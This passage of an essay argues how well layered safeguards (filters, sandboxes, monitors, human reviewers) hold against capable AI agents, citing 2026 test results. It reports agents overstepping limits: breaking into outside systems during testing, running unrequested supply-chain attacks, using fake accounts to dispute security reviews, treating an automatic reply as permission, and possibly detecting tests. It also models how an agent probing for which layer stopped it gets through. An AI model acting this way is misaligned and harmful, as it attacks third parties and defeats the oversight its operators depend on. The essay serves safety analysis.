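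His advice was to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrators' accounts, and practise isolating and restoring machines. These measures help against any capable attacker, human or not, and don't depend on where the model came from. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of defence for phishing, and defenders have to rely mostly on it against an open-weight model.

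Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a health service can't protect a population within hours. That strengthens the case for leaving dangerous biological knowledge out of an open model, even if a determined attacker could eventually put it back.

There is also a case for open models. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, needed one to analyse its logs, and a rule that kept every capable model closed would have removed that option.

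### Before there is a product

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, the Medicare website and the three organisations in Anthropic's tests did so during testing or training, where the safeguards of a finished product may not apply.

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, criticised proposals in which a company builds an AI system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He argued that this approach fails for advanced AI because tests on a finished system don't reliably predict what it will do after release, and because the system can do serious harm while it is still in development. The approach is sensible for cars, because a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

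In one example of an unreliable test, a researcher wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's inputs, but kept reproducing quickly everywhere else.

On harm during development, Korzekwa thought that an AI system without outside access might gain it by exploiting hardware flaws or manipulating the people who work on it. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction. In 2026 agents did reach outside systems during development, but they did so through software flaws or internet connections that people had left open. Government testers at AISI ran 122 hacking exercises with seven models, and some of the agents attacked real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately left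 the agents connected to the internet, which led Willison to call the outcome "entirely unsurprising".

A check before release can be worthwhile even if it comes too late to prevent harm in the laboratory. SecureBio found a fault in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests revealed. Despite his doubts about testing, Korzekwa allowed that rules modelled on product safety could be part of a good policy.

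Unlike the victim of an open-weight model, a laboratory controls every layer and can replace the ones it removes. Suppose a filter misses 5% of dangerous actions and the sandbox behind it fails to contain one in 1,000 of those that reach it. Together they let through one in 20,000. If the testers switch off the filter, the sandbox has to fail 20 times less often to keep the risk the same. Testers who can't show an improvement close to that should at least disconnect the machines from the internet.

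Everyday use of AI models by a laboratory's own staff needs similar care, because an agent that helps write training and monitoring software could introduce a fault into safeguards that customers later rely on.

### A component that looks for the holes

A safeguard's miss rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how long it will stop a capable model that is trying to get past it. Engineers can measure how often a pump breaks down and expect roughly the same rate next year, but such a model can make several attempts, compare the results and concentrate on whatever works.

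Suppose three independent layers each have one weak spot among ten possibilities, like a combination lock with three wheels. An action chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all three. An agent that works through the combinations undisturbed is certain to get through within 1,000 attempts. If it can also tell which layer stopped it, it can solve the layers one at a time and needs at most 30 attempts.

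The layers can still win if failed attempts attract attention. If there are *n* combinations and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the agent shut down, its chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1-(1-d)^n}{nd}$$

because the right combination is equally likely to come at any point, and the agent has to survive every failure before it. For an agent that solves the layers separately, *n* is 10 and the chance has to be cubed.

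| Chance that a failed attempt gets the agent shut down | Success if it can't tell which layer stopped it | Success if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 2% | 52% |

Every row has the same layers, but the rows differ in how much the agent can learn from a failure and how likely somebody is to stop it. An agent that hits a limit should therefore get as little detail as possible about which check it failed, and the staff should get the full details.

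In real layers of defence, a model may find openings that nobody knew about. OpenAI tested Astra by asking it to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. While doing so, Astra found and used two other flaws that the maintainers had not known about. A whole network can have such openings too. In Zero Energy, the network's defences stopped Sol every time but never stopped Astra.

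All of this matters only if an agent also attempts something harmful, and AISI tested how often that happens. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a September 2026 AISI simulation in which Astra did a security exercise with its hacking filters off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Some of Astra's actions targeted the people who served as a safeguard. For example, it used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

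Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for approval is a useful safeguard only if someone is there who can refuse. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say clearly which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked systems outside that scope.

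The simulation involved no real systems, and AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have detected that the setting was artificial. OpenAI's normal filters are also meant to block this behaviour. Part of the increase over Sol could reflect greater skill, since a weaker model may start an attack and fail to finish it, but greater skill is a problem for the layers outside the model whatever the model's intentions.

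### Layers as a way to gain time

One response is that layers remain valuable against a capable model because they slow it down and give people a chance to notice the attack. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a security team that reacted within 12 hours could have interrupted it. Haigh stressed that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a competent team. An attacker that has to defeat several layers also makes more mistakes that somebody might see.

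But the time is getting shorter. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the 12-hour team would sometimes have arrived too late. AISI also warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. OpenAI has already found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI had three before the attack on Hugging Face.

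### The case for not building such systems yet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *The Problem*, its summary of the case for a halt, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that systems as general as people would probably soon lead to ones that far surpass humans in science, economics and war.

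If that is right, there is strong reason to doubt premise 4. Rules and judges have different weaknesses when an attack is fixed in advance. But a system that understood computers and people much better than we do could adapt to each layer in turn, by finding a bug in the sandbox, misleading the judge and persuading the clerk. Its ability would then be a common cause of every failure. Training methods may share this weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, four of the seven methods might fail if capabilities became extreme or jumped suddenly.

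The best reply is that even layers with overlapping weaknesses help if each stops something the others miss. Systems also don't gain every ability at once, so layers that would be useless against a superintelligence could catch a weaker predecessor and give people a reason to halt development. But a halt is hard to enforce, and if only the careful developers observe it, the others will build the system with fewer layers.

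This reply is convincing for the models of 2026, which people have repeatedly caught and shut down, but much less convincing for a system whose first successful escape might be irreversible. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 50% to 5% would be an enormous improvement, but it would be a terrible reason to go ahead. Developers would also struggle to show they had reached even 5%, because the system they were testing could recognise the tests.

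### A model that puts less strain on the layers

A laboratory can also accept that the layers will weaken and put more effort into aligning the model. Suppose it runs 100,000 agent tasks a month and the model tries to exceed its permissions in 1% of them. If the layers stop 99% of these attempts, ten succeed each month and staff have 990 blocked ones to investigate. A better-aligned model that tries once in 10,000 tasks makes only ten attempts a month. With the same layers, one would succeed about every ten months, and staff would have time to investigate every attempt.

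The difference matters more as capability grows. If a stronger model gets past the layers 20% of the time instead of 1%, the first laboratory has 200 successful attempts a month and the second has two. This is a good argument for prioritising alignment in highly capable systems, and it is compatible with keeping every other layer.

It is hard to know which kind of model one has. In OpenAI's hacking exercises, Astra kept to its authorised targets far better than Sol, but in AISI's simulation it completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct because the situations differed, but someone who had seen only one would have been badly wrong about the other. A flaw in training also affects every copy of a model at once, which may have happened in July, when about 700 agents joined the same attack. Anyone who steals the model can also train away its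 good behaviour.
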